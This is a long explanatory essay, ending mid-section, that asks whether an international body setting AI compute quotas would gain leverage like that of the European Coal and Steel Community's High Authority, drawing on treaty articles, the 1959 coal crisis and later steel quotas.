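# Would an international body that sets AI compute quotas gain the kind of leverage given to the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community?

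## What are the High Authority and a compute quota, and what counts as leverage?

In 1951 six European states placed their coal and steel industries under a common executive, the High Authority, and gave it certain powers over output, prices and investment. Some researchers now propose an international body that would cap the computing power used to build artificial intelligence (AI), or divide it among states and firms. The question is whether such a body would have more or less economic and political leverage than the High Authority had.

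### The High Authority

The High Authority was the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded the Community with a treaty signed in Paris on 18 April 1951. The treaty came into force on 23 July 1952, according to *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* from CVCE, an online archive of European history at the University of Luxembourg. The High Authority began work on 10 August 1952.

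The High Authority had nine members, with no more than two from any one country. Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, CVCE copy), the six governments chose eight of them by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. Members served for six years and could not take instructions from any government. They could not hold any interest in a coal or steel business during their term or for three years after it. They voted by majority, so a decision could bind a member state even if its own nationals on the High Authority had opposed it.

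People at the time called such a body "supranational", meaning that it stood above the states and its decisions bound governments and firms without each government's separate consent. The historian Seidel (2009), in *Supranational Ideals and Pragmatic Choices*, describes the High Authority as a hybrid of an international organisation and a national administration. It could fine firms and demand information from them. It also had its own income, from a levy on coal and steel production, and could negotiate loans. Seidel considers these powers far greater than an international organisation normally has.

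The idea came from Jean Monnet, the head of France's planning commission, and Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced it on 9 May 1950. It covered coal and steel partly because they were used to make weapons. In his declaration, on the European Union's page *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, Schuman promised to change the destiny of regions that had long made "munitions of war", and to make a war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". According to CVCE's *The Monnet Plan*, French officials feared above all that cartels would control German steel and that the steel would go into weapons.

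Reconstruction mattered as much, because coal was still Europe's main source of energy and the steelworks of eastern France needed a lot of it. Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands had temporarily withdrawn from the international coal trade, so the only available deposits were in West Germany's Ruhr, as CVCE explains in *The origins of the Schuman Plan* (1997). A common pool would give France a secure claim on that coal.

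Both concerns came from the fear that Germany would again dominate its neighbours' economies. Monnet described the problem in his *Discussion paper* of 3 May 1950, six days before the announcement. Germany was asking to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tonnes while French output was stagnating or falling. Monnet expected France to refuse, the Americans to insist, and France to give in. The Allies still controlled Ruhr industry through an International Ruhr Authority. But according to Alter and Steinberg's *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007), by 1949 the United States clearly meant to create a sovereign Germany largely free of such oversight. France was therefore about to lose its hold over German industry. The High Authority replaced that hold with one that Germany could accept, because it bound France on the same terms.

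The Community's founders wanted more coal and steel, at lower prices and with equal access for buyers. The Schuman Declaration contrasted the plan with international cartels, which hold back supply to keep profits high, and the treaty allowed the Community to act directly on production only when absolutely necessary. Compulsory production quotas were a remedy for a "manifest crisis", the treaty's term for a grave slump. A body that limits computing power would impose restrictions in normal times too.

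The other feature is that the governments kept some control over the High Authority. Monnet had wanted a highly independent planning body, but the Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers, made up of one minister from each government, whose assent the High Authority needed for its strongest measures.

The High Authority lasted fifteen years. The *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission* (1965, CVCE copy) merged the executives of the six states' three European Communities. Under it, the new Commission, today's European Commission, replaced the High Authority and took over its powers on 1 July 1967. The coal and steel treaty remained in force until 23 July 2002, so when the Commission acted on steel after 1967, it used powers that the six states had written for the High Authority.

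### Training, inference and the chips behind them

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find good values for those numbers through training, which means repeatedly running the model on huge amounts of text or other data, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. Using the trained model is called inference, and each use also takes some calculation.

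Both activities run on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Firms install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections between them. "Compute" means this computing power, and sometimes the chips themselves.

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Suppose a firm trains a model on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10¹⁹ per second together. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so at full speed the run uses about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That total is the model's training compute. Like kilowatt-hours of electricity, it measures the amount used rather than the rate of use, so a firm can reach the same total with fewer chips over a longer time.

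A developer pays a large cost once to train a model, whereas inference costs little per request but recurs for as long as anyone uses the model. Both can improve a model's answers. A developer can have a finished model reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such methods can greatly change the risk a model poses without adding any training compute. A rule that counts only training would miss them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions whether a limit should also cover inference and the further training that developers do after the main run.

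### Why limit compute?

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build an advanced model. Anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them, but compute comes from chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who do not speak for the UN, bases its case on this difference. It argues that advanced AI requires compute, and that the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, or about a thousandfold every five years. Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide. An authority can physically keep chips from someone, which it cannot do with an algorithm already in circulation, and it can measure chips by their speed, their memory and the links between them. The supply is also concentrated, with a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, making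 about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives much the same list and warns that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, ending the control that a concentrated supply chain now allows. The need for physical hardware looks more durable than that concentration.

The case is weakest where it links compute to danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls that relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and regards fixed thresholds as short-sighted. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. This objection weakens compute as a measure of risk more than it weakens the idea that control over compute gives power, since a firm may badly want more chips whether or not they make its models dangerous.

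Some laws already set thresholds for training compute, but crossing one imposes duties on a developer without stopping it from training. The European Union's AI Act uses a FLOP threshold, as did US Executive Order 14110 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that these thresholds are attractive because they let regulators identify potentially dangerous models early and give them extra attention.

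### A ceiling and a quota

Proposals to limit AI compute take two forms. A training ceiling caps the compute of any single training run at the same level for everyone. A compute quota is an amount of chips or compute that a body assigns to a particular state or firm out of a limited total.

Under a training ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, the firm with 10,000 chips would have to stop its training run after about eleven and a half days. It could then train a different model up to the same limit, or use all its chips for inference. It could also buy another 10,000 chips. Every other developer in the world would face the same limit, and none would need to ask the body for anything.

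Suppose instead that the body allows 100,000 AI chips in total and assigns 50,000 to one state, 30,000 to a second and 20,000 to a third. If the first state passes 10,000 of its chips to the firm, the firm may train for the full hundred days, because the quota does not limit individual runs. But a company in the third state that wants 30,000 chips cannot have them unless the body takes some from another state. Because giving chips to one claimant leaves fewer for the others, all of them have a reason to seek the favor of whoever decides.

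A training ceiling would begin to work like a quota if the body granted exemptions, because it would then be choosing among applicants. Conversely, a treaty could divide the total by a fixed formula, such as population, and leave the body with nothing to decide. The important factor in both cases is allocation discretion, the freedom to decide who gets how much.

As of October 2026 no international body holds either power. Individual states restrict exports of advanced chips under their own national law. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a more modest international scheme as "under discussion" among computer scientists. Developers would give notice before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power would check the notice before granting access. This could develop into a licensing system that reserves large-scale compute for certified developers in participating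 countries. Such a system would decide who may use large-scale compute, but it would not divide a fixed total among them.

### What counts as leverage

Economic leverage is the ability to change prices, output or incomes by granting or withholding an input. A body that can halve a steelworks' coal supply can raise the price of steel and put people out of work.

Political leverage is the ability to use control of an input, such as coal or chips, to get governments or firms to act on other matters. A body that allocates coal would have it if it could get a government to sign a border treaty by promising it coal. Similarly, a body that allocates chips could offer a larger allocation to a state that agreed to ban a class of weapons. Making a state observe its chip limit would not count, because that only enforces the original rule.

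The Schuman Declaration called the coal and steel pool a first step towards a European federation, which the High Authority's founders expected to reach by giving the six countries common interests. Political leverage, as used here, includes concessions that a body extracts by threatening to cut supplies, but not changes of outlook that grow out of shared markets.

Five tests help to estimate how much leverage a body has:

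1. How scarce is the input? Permission to buy something is worth little if everyone can already have as much as they want. The High Authority inherited a shortage, and Monnet drafted the treaty with scarce supply in mind. A compute body could create scarcity itself, by setting the total below what buyers would otherwise use.
2. How hard is the input to replace? In 1950 the steelworks of eastern France had nowhere but the Ruhr to turn to for coal. AI developers have some alternatives to raw computing power. They can write more efficient algorithms, or train a small model to imitate a larger one. They can also adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.
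3. How much discretion does the body have? It cannot reward a friend or punish an opponent if it has to treat everyone alike. The High Authority worked under a treaty that outlawed discrimination among producers, buyers and consumers.
4. Can the body enforce its decisions? It has to learn when somebody breaks a limit, and it needs a penalty that hurts more than the extra coal or chips are worth.
5. Can its members overrule it? A vote in a council of governments is the open way to do so. A powerful member can also ignore the body, or leave it.

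A very bad result on one test can cancel good results on the others. Scarcity and the difficulty of replacement determine how much a permission is worth to the state or firm that wants it. Discretion determines whether the body can ask for anything in return. Enforcement and independence from the members determine whether anyone has to take the demand seriously. A training ceiling that no one could evade or vote down might cost AI firms billions and still give the body that administered it almost nothing to bargain with, if that body had no discretion over it.

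## What could the High Authority order on output, prices and investment?

In normal times the High Authority could order very little about how much coal and steel firms produced. It could demand information from firms, tax their output and set maximum prices, but it could limit production only in a slump and divide up supplies only in a shortage. The treaty gave each power its own trigger and penalty (1951 English text, in CVCE 1997), and national ministers' say over its use ranged from none to a veto.

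The High Authority could take some measures after only consulting the Council of Ministers, even if the ministers objected. Others needed the Council's assent, which normally meant the votes of four of the six governments, including at least one that produced 20% or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. According to *European Coal and Steel Community* (Philip, 1951), a report to the Council of Europe's assembly, that government had to be France or Germany. If the ministers split three to three, France and Germany could carry the proposal together, provided that the High Authority maintained it after a second reading. A few measures needed all six votes.

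| Power | Trigger | Who decided | If the ministers disagreed | Maximum penalty for firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 47: information | Any need for information | High Authority alone | Made no difference | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
| Articles 49 and 50: levy | Need for funds | High Authority up to 1%; above that, two-thirds of the Council as well | Rate could not exceed 1% | Surcharge of 5% per quarter of delay |
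| Article 54: investment | A firm's investment plan | High Authority alone | Made no difference, except for loans to supporting works, which needed all six votes | The sum wrongly spent |
| Article 57: indirect means | Any problem with output | High Authority, working with governments | A government could decline to help | None |
| Article 58: slump quotas | High Authority found a manifest crisis | High Authority, with the Council's assent | No quotas | Value of the excess output |
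| Article 59: shortage allocation | High Authority found a serious shortage | All six ministers together | High Authority divided supplies among the states | Twice the value of goods undelivered or diverted |
| Article 61: maximum prices | High Authority judged them necessary for the treaty's aims | High Authority, after consulting the Council | Made no difference | Twice the value of the irregular sales, or four times for a second offence |
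| Article 61: minimum prices | Manifest crisis, present or imminent | High Authority, after consulting the Council | Made no difference | Same as for maximum prices |

### Information and money

Article 47 let the High Authority gather the information it needed for its work and check it on the spot. Article 86 gave its inspectors the same rights in each country as that country's own tax officials (treaty text from CVCE). If a firm refused to open its books, the High Authority could fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continued to refuse. It could do all this without a vote by ministers. It had to keep firms' trade secrets, including their costs, and a firm could sue for damages if it failed to.

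De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, calls the levy "a genuine European tax". The High Authority counted 574 mining firms and 434 iron and steel firms that had to pay it, and appointed twenty banks to collect it. It set the first rate at 0.3% of the value of output in January 1953, raised it to 0.9% that July, then lowered it in steps to 0.2% in 1963. All of these rates were below the 1% threshold for needing approval from two-thirds of the Council, or four governments.

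Governments could not withhold this income, so the High Authority was harder to put under financial pressure than a body funded by national contributions. But Article 50 limited the levy to administration, help for displaced workers, research and support for the High Authority's loans and guarantees, which left little money to reward cooperative governments. De Feo found that the High Authority always consulted the ministers before fixing the levy, even though the treaty did not require it. When it cleared a reduction with them in 1955, the Community's parliamentary assembly accused it of giving up its independence.

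### Investment

The High Authority had limited power over investment. Article 54 let it require firms to submit their investment plans in advance. It could then issue a reasoned opinion on a plan, send it to the firm's government and include it in a published list. But an opinion was the weakest of the treaty's three kinds of legal act and normally bound nobody. A decision bound whoever received it in every detail, while a recommendation bound them to an aim but let them choose the means.

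The one exception was an investment plan that depended on subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty prohibited. The High Authority's adverse opinion on such a plan had the force of a decision, but the firm could still go ahead if it used only its own funds.

Two steelworks might each want to build a rolling mill for 100 million francs. If the High Authority gives the first plan an adverse opinion because it thinks Europe already has too many rolling mills, the steelworks can still borrow the whole sum from a bank and build. The second plan would need an illegal state subsidy to break even, so an adverse opinion on that ground is binding and bars the steelworks from using outside money. It can still build the mill if it has 100 million francs in retained profits. If it uses 40 million of its own and borrows 60 million, the High Authority can fine it up to the amount it spent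 in breach of the ban.

The High Authority therefore had no general power to stop a firm from adding capacity. The treaty also left ownership of the industries unchanged, so the High Authority could not take over a mine and close it. A compute quota would be much stricter, since a firm that had used up its allocation could not install more chips even if it had the cash to buy them.

The High Authority could lend money to firms. Philip explained to the assembly that firms could ignore its advice at their own risk, and would lose only its financial help. In April 1954 the High Authority borrowed $100 million from the US government, and put three quarters of it into industrial investment and the rest into workers' housing. According to De Feo, firms paid much lower interest on these loans than they would have paid on similar loans in most countries. But the High Authority had decided that its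 loans should cover no more than 30% of the cost of an investment, so even firms that followed its advice had to find at least 70% of the money elsewhere.

### Prices and indirect means

Article 57 required the High Authority to prefer indirect methods of influencing output. It could act on prices and foreign trade, or work with governments to steady consumption, especially by public services. For example, a government might bring forward its state railway's orders for rails in a poor year. The High Authority could use quotas or allocation only if it judged that these methods were not enough.

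The High Authority's strongest power in normal times was over prices. Article 61 of the treaty, reproduced in CVCE's *Articles from the Treaty establishing the ECSC relating to prices* (1951), let it set a maximum price for any coal or steel product if it thought this necessary for the treaty's aims, which included the lowest possible prices. It had to consult the Council on whether to set a maximum and at what level, but did not need the Council's agreement. It could set minimum prices only when a manifest crisis existed or was imminent. If it did not act, the Council could ask it to, but only by a unanimous vote.

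A maximum price can leave sellers to decide who gets the goods. If steel would sell for 120 francs a tonne in an open market and the High Authority capped it at 100, buyers would want more than the mills produced. The treaty limited the mills' choice among buyers by banning discrimination, above all by nationality. But to decide how much coal went to Italy and how much to Belgium, the High Authority needed its power to allocate supplies in a shortage.

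Two smaller powers came closer to direct orders. If a dominant firm ignored the High Authority's recommendations about misuse of its position, the High Authority could set the firm's prices or give it a production programme, after consulting the firm's government. The High Authority could also make sellers bind their customers to the treaty's pricing rules. If a buyer broke those rules repeatedly, the High Authority could temporarily cut it off from the Community's coal and steel. This power came nearest to a threat to withhold an input, but it was a penalty for breaking pricing rules, and the buyer could appeal to the Community's Court.

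### Quotas in a slump

Article 58 allowed the High Authority to set production quotas if it judged that falling demand had caused a manifest crisis and that indirect methods would not be enough. It first had to consult the Consultative Committee, a panel with equal numbers of producers, workers, and consumers and dealers. It then needed the Council's assent, which the ministers refused for coal in 1959 but gave for the Commission's steel quotas in the 1980s. If the High Authority did not want quotas, the ministers could force it to introduce them, but only if all six agreed.

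Once it had the Council's assent, the High Authority set the quotas itself. The treaty required it to consult the firms and set the quotas on an "equitable basis". The High Authority could also choose a milder method, charging firms for every tonne above a reference level and using the money to support firms that had fallen below it and keep their workers in jobs.

The fine for exceeding a quota could not be more than the value of the excess output. This was a fairly weak deterrent, so the quotas depended heavily on inspectors catching violations. Suppose a steelworks spends 80 francs to make a tonne that sells for 100. An illegal tonne earns it 20 francs if nobody notices and loses it 80 if the High Authority imposes the maximum fine of 100. On average, the steelworks gains from cheating as long as the chance of discovery is below one in five.

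The quotas were also easy to end. If any government proposed ending them, they lapsed unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them. If the High Authority proposed it, the Council could keep them only by a unanimous vote.

### Allocation in a shortage

Article 59 applied when the High Authority found a serious shortage that indirect methods could not solve. The High Authority had to consult the Consultative Committee and inform the Council, and then it proposed measures unless all six ministers voted to stop it. A court challenge to the finding would have been difficult, because the Court could not normally review the High Authority's economic judgment.

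The ministers then had the first chance to divide the available coal and steel between the coal and steel industries, other users and exports. If they agreed unanimously, the High Authority turned their priorities into production programmes that firms had to carry out.

If even one minister disagreed, the High Authority itself divided the supplies among the states, "on the basis of consumption and exports and independently of the location of production". Suppose three countries mine 60, 20 and 0 million tonnes of coal, 80 million in total, but normally use or export 50, 30 and 20 million, 100 million in total. A proportional division, which is one natural reading of the rule, would give them 40, 24 and 16 million. The country that mined 60 million would have to give up 20 million. In 1951 the obvious candidate to give up coal was West Germany, which had the Ruhr.

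The High Authority allocated supplies only to coal and steel firms. Each government distributed its country's share at home, consulting the High Authority on how much should go to exports and to the coal and steel industries. An Italian power station short of coal, for example, would have had to ask the Italian government for more.

The High Authority could, however, penalise a government by allocating its country less of the rationed product. If a government gave its coal and steel industries a smaller share and the Community's production of coal or steel fell as a result, the High Authority had to cut that country's next allocation of the product by the same amount. For most other breaches by a state, it needed the consent of two-thirds of the Council to impose a penalty.

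So if the ministers deadlocked, the High Authority could not impose quotas in a slump, but in a shortage it had full control over the division among states. A minister who opposed slump quotas therefore only had to help deny them a majority, while blocking agreement in a shortage made sense only for a country that expected to do better under the High Authority's division than under the proposed one. The shortage system was also harder to end. The High Authority could end it unless all six ministers objected, but the ministers could end it on their own initiative only if they were unanimous.

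A plausible reason for the difference is that deadlock over sharing scarce coal favours the countries that mine it, because they can keep it, whereas deadlock over quotas in a slump leaves firms selling at poor prices. Philip defended the emergency powers as a way to prevent "the shameless exploitation of certain members of the community by others". He also noted that the European Coal Committee had shared out coal in this way at the end of the war, and that the International Authority for the Ruhr still did. He told the assembly that allocation needed the Council's assent, but under the treaty text only restrictions on exports to countries outside the Community did.

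### Which power is closer to a compute quota?

The High Authority's power to allocate coal and steel in a shortage is a better comparison than its power to set production quotas in a slump. Buyers in a slump can get all the coal and steel they want, so a body that hands out production quotas can offer something only to producers. Demand for AI chips has exceeded supply, so a body that divided them would face buyers who wanted more than they could get, as the High Authority would have done under Article 59. It might also assign shares to states and leave each government to distribute them.

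Under an allocation rule like Article 59's, a country would get no extra chips for making them, which would be a large concession from Taiwan. But a rule based on past consumption would give the most chips to countries that already have the most data centres. A country that had barely started building them would get few, and would have good reason to ask the body for an exception.

The High Authority could ration only after it had found an existing shortage, whereas a body that capped compute would create the shortage itself, so the comparison fails on this point. If factories could make 200,000 chips and the body allowed 100,000, its decision would cause the shortfall of 100,000.

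A cap on total compute would give the body a kind of control that the High Authority never had. Every new coal mine made the High Authority's allocations less valuable, and a big enough increase in output would have ended the shortage. Under a cap, a new chip factory would not increase anyone's allocation, and the body could make allocations more valuable by lowering the total.

A compute cap would also create opponents that the High Authority did not have. Chip makers would lose sales, and almost everyone could get more chips without the cap, so producers and buyers would both have a reason to press their governments to lift it. Rationing coal in a shortage does not reduce the mines' sales, because they already sell everything they can dig, and it prevents a scramble in which some countries would go without.

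A compute quota would also resemble Article 58 in holding output below what the factories could produce, but it would do so while buyers wanted more. The High Authority could not have limited output during a shortage, because Article 58 applied only when demand was too low. It also could not easily have created a new power to do so. For cases that the treaty did not foresee, Article 95 required the agreement of all six ministers, and the measure had to serve the Community's existing aims, which included economic expansion.

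The choice between the two articles would matter most when members disagreed. If the AI body's treaty followed Article 58, a deadlock would mean no limit on compute. If it followed Article 59, the limit would stand and the body's officials would decide how many chips each country got.

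## How much leverage did these powers give it in practice?

In practice the High Authority had much less leverage than its powers on paper suggest. By 1959 it had not used its power to share out scarce coal, and steel firms widely ignored its pricing rules. In May of that year the ministers refused its request for production quotas. The Commission, which by then held the same powers, first imposed compulsory quotas in 1980, on steel, when most governments wanted it to use those powers.

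### Sharing out coal and capping its price

The shortage that had shaped the treaty was already easing when the common market for coal, iron ore and scrap metal opened on 10 February 1953. The ECSC High Authority's *Changes in the markets for coal, iron ore and scrap metal (1952–1953)* (1953) shows that the six countries imported 7.2 million tonnes of American coal in the last quarter of 1951 but only 2.5 million in the last quarter of 1952. Stocks at the pits rose from 3 million tonnes in March 1952 to 8.7 million a year later. Only certain grades were still hard to get, above all the coking coal that steelworks needed.

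The High Authority decided not to apply the treaty's shortage article, on condition that the mines delivered the tonnages they had declared available and that exports of coking coal and coke outside the Community did not exceed the previous quarter's level. It kept provisional allocations in force for coal until the end of March and for scrap until 15 March, but only to cover the transition from the old national rules to the new ones.

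Coal supplies became tight again during the boom that began in late 1954, but the High Authority still did not ration coal. Its annual report, *Septième rapport général sur l'activité de la Communauté* (1959), confirms that it had so far used neither allocation nor production quotas. The report attributes this to the absence of a true shortage, since buyers could always get enough coal by importing it at a higher price. The cheaper coal from inside the Community did run short, and the sales organisations of the Ruhr mines shared it out through their own delivery plans. The High Authority thought these plans achieved most of what an official allocation would have done.

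So during the boom the Ruhr's sellers decided who got the cheap coal, and they received any favours those decisions could earn. Coal then went into surplus and stayed there through the 1960s. The High Authority never tested its shortage power on governments that badly needed coal, so we can learn very little from the Community's history about how much leverage that power could have given.

The High Authority did use its power over prices. In March 1953 it replaced the six governments' controls on coal prices with maximum prices for the main coalfields. For each category of coal, it capped a coalfield's average price and the price of any single grade, with special ceilings for a few scarce grades. If the average was capped at 50 marks a tonne and single grades at 56, mines could sell half their coal at 55 marks and half at 45.

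The High Authority feared that without price ceilings, producers would raise prices sharply to make up for years of government control. Buyers would not have cut their consumption much, and monopoly organisations still handled sales between countries. But the High Authority also wanted to avoid sudden changes, so it set the ceilings close to existing prices. For Germany, it kept the price level that the federal government had just decided on, after persuading the government to adjust the details. The ceilings mostly continued what governments were already doing and seem to have had little effect of their own.

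The High Authority had a better bargaining position over subsidies and special discounts, because the treaty's transitional rules let it decide which could continue. German mines, for example, had to sell coal to favoured customers at discounts that averaged between 5 and 15 marks a tonne. The High Authority ended the discounts for power stations, gas works and seagoing ships. It let river shipping keep a smaller discount, but only if the mines gave the same one to every Rhine shipping company that bought its coal in Germany, whatever its nationality.

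Here the High Authority could grant a permission, refuse it or attach conditions, as a compute body could if it had the power to grant exemptions. But the High Authority's conditions concerned only the coal trade, and it had to review the permissions after 31 March 1954.

The High Authority had a similar opportunity in Belgium, where coal was expensive to mine. The treaty let it support Belgian coal for a few years with a levy on the cheaper German and Dutch mines. In May 1955 it issued a decision fixing the price list for Belgian coal. The Community's Court then had to consider whether the High Authority could fix the list and set it at a reduced level, in a case available on BAILII, a free database of court judgments. The mines receiving the money had little choice but to accept some control over their prices.

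### Published prices and the Monnet margin

In steel, the High Authority relied mainly on making prices public. Firms had to publish their prices so that buyers could compare offers and notice if a mill charged them more than other buyers. The High Authority's *Decision No 30-53* (1953) required firms to sell at exactly the prices and terms on their lists, and prohibited hidden discounts such as extra time to pay. The one exception was that a mill could go below its list price to match a competitor's published price. For example, a mill that listed its steel at 100 francs a tonne could quote 96 if a competitor had published a price of 96.

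In a 1954 report, the High Authority admitted that firms broke its price rules more often than they followed them, according to Alter and Steinberg. It could not stop the cheating, so it made some of the violations legal. Under the "Monnet margin", named after the High Authority's first president, firms could depart from their published prices by up to 2.5% without publishing a new price list. The mill in the example could now charge anything from 97.50 to 102.50 francs.

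French and Italian steel producers opposed the margin, and in December 1954 the Court declared it illegal. The High Authority could not enforce the strict rule, and the treaty did not allow it to adopt a looser one. Alter and Steinberg conclude that the High Authority was the only actor truly held to the Community's rules.

At the time, the political scientist Ernst Haas took the margin as a sign of flexibility, while the economist William Diebold thought it showed that the High Authority could not carry out its own policy. Diebold's view fits the order of events better, since the High Authority loosened the rule only after most firms had broken it.

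Governments were no easier to discipline. According to a document published by PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, governments that had set maximum steel prices were supposed to abolish them when the common market opened. Alter and Steinberg found that the French government kept controlling steel prices anyway and compensated its producers with cheap credit.

The German government also began paying a bonus to coal miners in 1956. According to the historian Shaev, the High Authority later ruled that the bonus broke the treaty's ban on state aid. The Dutch Coal Association challenged it, and the Court found it illegal in 1961. Germany repealed it in 1964, after three more years of prodding from the High Authority, so German mines had the advantage for eight years.

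Part of the difficulty was that the High Authority depended on the industries it supervised. Kaiser's *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration* shows that industry associations and national governments largely controlled the hiring of industry experts for its most important departments. Its director for coal, Hermann Dehnen, had worked for the German coal cartel from 1933 to 1945. He reported on talks in Bonn with the German economics ministry and the Ruhr mines about new coal price rules in *Nouvelle réglementation des prix du charbon au 1er avril 1954* (1954).

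Kaiser counts 104 proposed mergers and acquisitions that the High Authority had dealt with by 1958, 46 of them German. It prohibited none of them. It also accepted a cartel that steel producers formed in 1953 to fix their export prices. The High Authority argued that mergers made the industry more efficient, and some surely did, so the lack of prohibitions alone does not prove that industry had captured it. But because it never refused a merger, it could not get much from companies in return for approval.

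### The scrap scheme and the Meroni judgment

The High Authority also moved money between firms in the market for scrap metal. Steelworks melt down scrap to make new steel, and a slight shortage can make its price jump. Italy had little scrap of its own and imported 637,000 tonnes in 1952, two-thirds of it from outside the Community at much higher prices. The High Authority expected that once the borders opened, Italian buyers would turn to French and German scrap and push up its price for everyone.

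The High Authority responded with an equalisation scheme, under which all scrap users shared the extra cost of imports. Suppose the Community's steelworks use 90 tonnes of local scrap at $40 a tonne and 10 tonnes of imported scrap at $60. The fund pays importers the $20-a-tonne difference, $200 in total, and recovers it by charging $2 on each of the 100 tonnes. Every steelworks then pays $42 a tonne, and none gains by outbidding the others for local scrap. The High Authority also set maximum prices for scrap.

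Whoever set the charge and decided which scrap qualified for support could make one steelworks richer and another poorer. The High Authority left much of this work to two private bodies in Brussels that scrap users had set up. The Italian steelmaker Meroni challenged an order to pay its contributions, and the Court annulled the order in June 1958. It ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined administrative tasks to outside bodies under its supervision, but not decisions that involved wide discretion and amounted to economic policy.

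The judgment in *Meroni v High Authority* still limits what the European Union's institutions can delegate. It meant the High Authority had to make the difficult decisions about money itself and defend them in court. If a compute body had a similar rule, it could not let a committee of AI firms decide who got which chips, even though those firms would know most about how they use the chips.

### The coal crisis of 1959

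Demand for coal began to fall in the second half of 1957, and the decline accelerated from January 1958. An ordinary recession caused part of the decline, but buyers were also moving to other fuels, as CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* describes. Oil was plentiful and easier to use, and coal consumption in homes and factories kept falling from 1950 to 1970. American coal also became very cheap to import because transatlantic shipping costs had collapsed. Even Ruhr coal, the most competitive in Europe, remained unsold.

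Importers had made matters worse during the boom by signing contracts for American coal that ran for up to three years. The coal kept arriving at boom prices after demand had fallen. In its 1959 report, the ECSC High Authority explained that it had lacked the power to restrict such contracts. It had also wanted to finance stocks of coal so that mines could keep working through a slump, but it could not get the required consent of all six governments.

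These developments weakened the High Authority well before any minister voted against it. France had wanted the Community mainly to secure German coking coal, but Alter and Steinberg note that this access lost its importance once American coking coal became abundant and cheap. A Lorraine steelworks that could buy coal from Virginia had much less reason to care how the High Authority might allocate Ruhr coal.

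By the spring of 1959, according to TIME magazine, the Ruhr had more than 14 million tons of surplus coal and Belgium had another 7 million. The Ruhr mines had laid off 20,000 miners. The High Authority had urged governments for months to cut production, with little success. It now asked the Council to agree that a manifest crisis existed, so that it could set production quotas and limit imports.

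On 4 May 1959, the German representative and Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister in the chair, each put proposals to the Council (CVCE, *The Special Council of Ministers (4-14 May 1959)*). The High Authority sent its own plan on 11 May. The ministers voted on that plan in Strasbourg on 14 May and split three to three (Laybourn 1959, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*). The reasons in the table come from Laybourn, CVCE and TIME.

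| Government | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| France | Against | Considered the plan too close to state direction of industry, wanted measures suited to each country, and feared that cutting French output to help Belgium would export unemployment to France |
| West Germany | Against | Feared a move towards a centrally controlled economy, and preferred tariffs on coal from outside the Community and taxes on competing fuels |
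| Italy | Against | Wanted to keep buying cheap American coal |
| Belgium | For | Had the mines worst hit by the crisis |
| Luxembourg | For | Also wanted American coal, and committed itself only after repeated requests from Jeanneney |
| Netherlands | For | Laybourn records no separate reason |

The one difference in CVCE's account is that all six governments opposed direct intervention by the High Authority. Laybourn's version is more likely to be right, because he was reporting from Strasbourg the next day, gave each country's vote, and described how Luxembourg's minister made up his mind.

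Either France or Germany could have saved the plan by changing its vote, but Italy alone could not, because the majority had to include one of the two large producers. The High Authority had nothing to offer France or Germany. Germany was already protecting its mines with a tariff of $4.76 a ton on American coal, and Jeanneney pointed out that each government remained free to restrict its own imports. Governments that could protect themselves did not need the High Authority's quotas, which would have forced their mines to produce less.

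Belgium made a credible threat and got more out of the meeting than the High Authority did. Belgium's economics minister had warned that the country would separate its coal market from the Community's unless the Council found a solution. By the evening the ministers had agreed to an aid package that raised the money for partly unemployed Belgian miners from $2 million to $5 million, allowed Belgium to subsidise lower coal prices, and had the High Authority pay part of the labour costs of closing pits. The ministers refused only its proposal to continue paying Belgian mines to store coal.

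After 1959, the High Authority could still act when governments were deadlocked, as long as the treaty did not require the ministers' assent. When cheap imported steel undercut the Community's mills in the early 1960s, the governments could not agree on a common tariff. The High Authority then used its own powers to issue two recommendations, which obliged them to aim for a minimum tariff of 9%, Italy's rate at the time. The French government complained about the method, according to CVCE, but had no vote to block it.

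The High Authority did not always dare to use its powers. In 1966 steel producers in the Community formed a cartel that Kaiser considers obviously illegal. France had just ended a six-month boycott of Council meetings, and the High Authority tolerated the cartel to avoid another confrontation.

### The steel quotas of the 1980s

A worldwide steel slump began in 1974. In its first year, steel prices inside the Community fell by 40% and export prices fell by half. Many mills kept producing because an extra tonne still sold for more than it cost to make, which pushed prices down further.

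The Commission, which now held the High Authority's powers, began with voluntary measures. It monitored the market, recommended prices and negotiated output targets with Eurofer, an association of steel producers founded in 1976. From 1977 Étienne Davignon, the commissioner responsible for industry, added minimum prices and made aid conditional on closing capacity. But small, efficient mills around Brescia in northern Italy refused to cooperate, and some French and German firms gave secret rebates or delivered more than they had agreed. The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules, but a new price war broke out in 1980.

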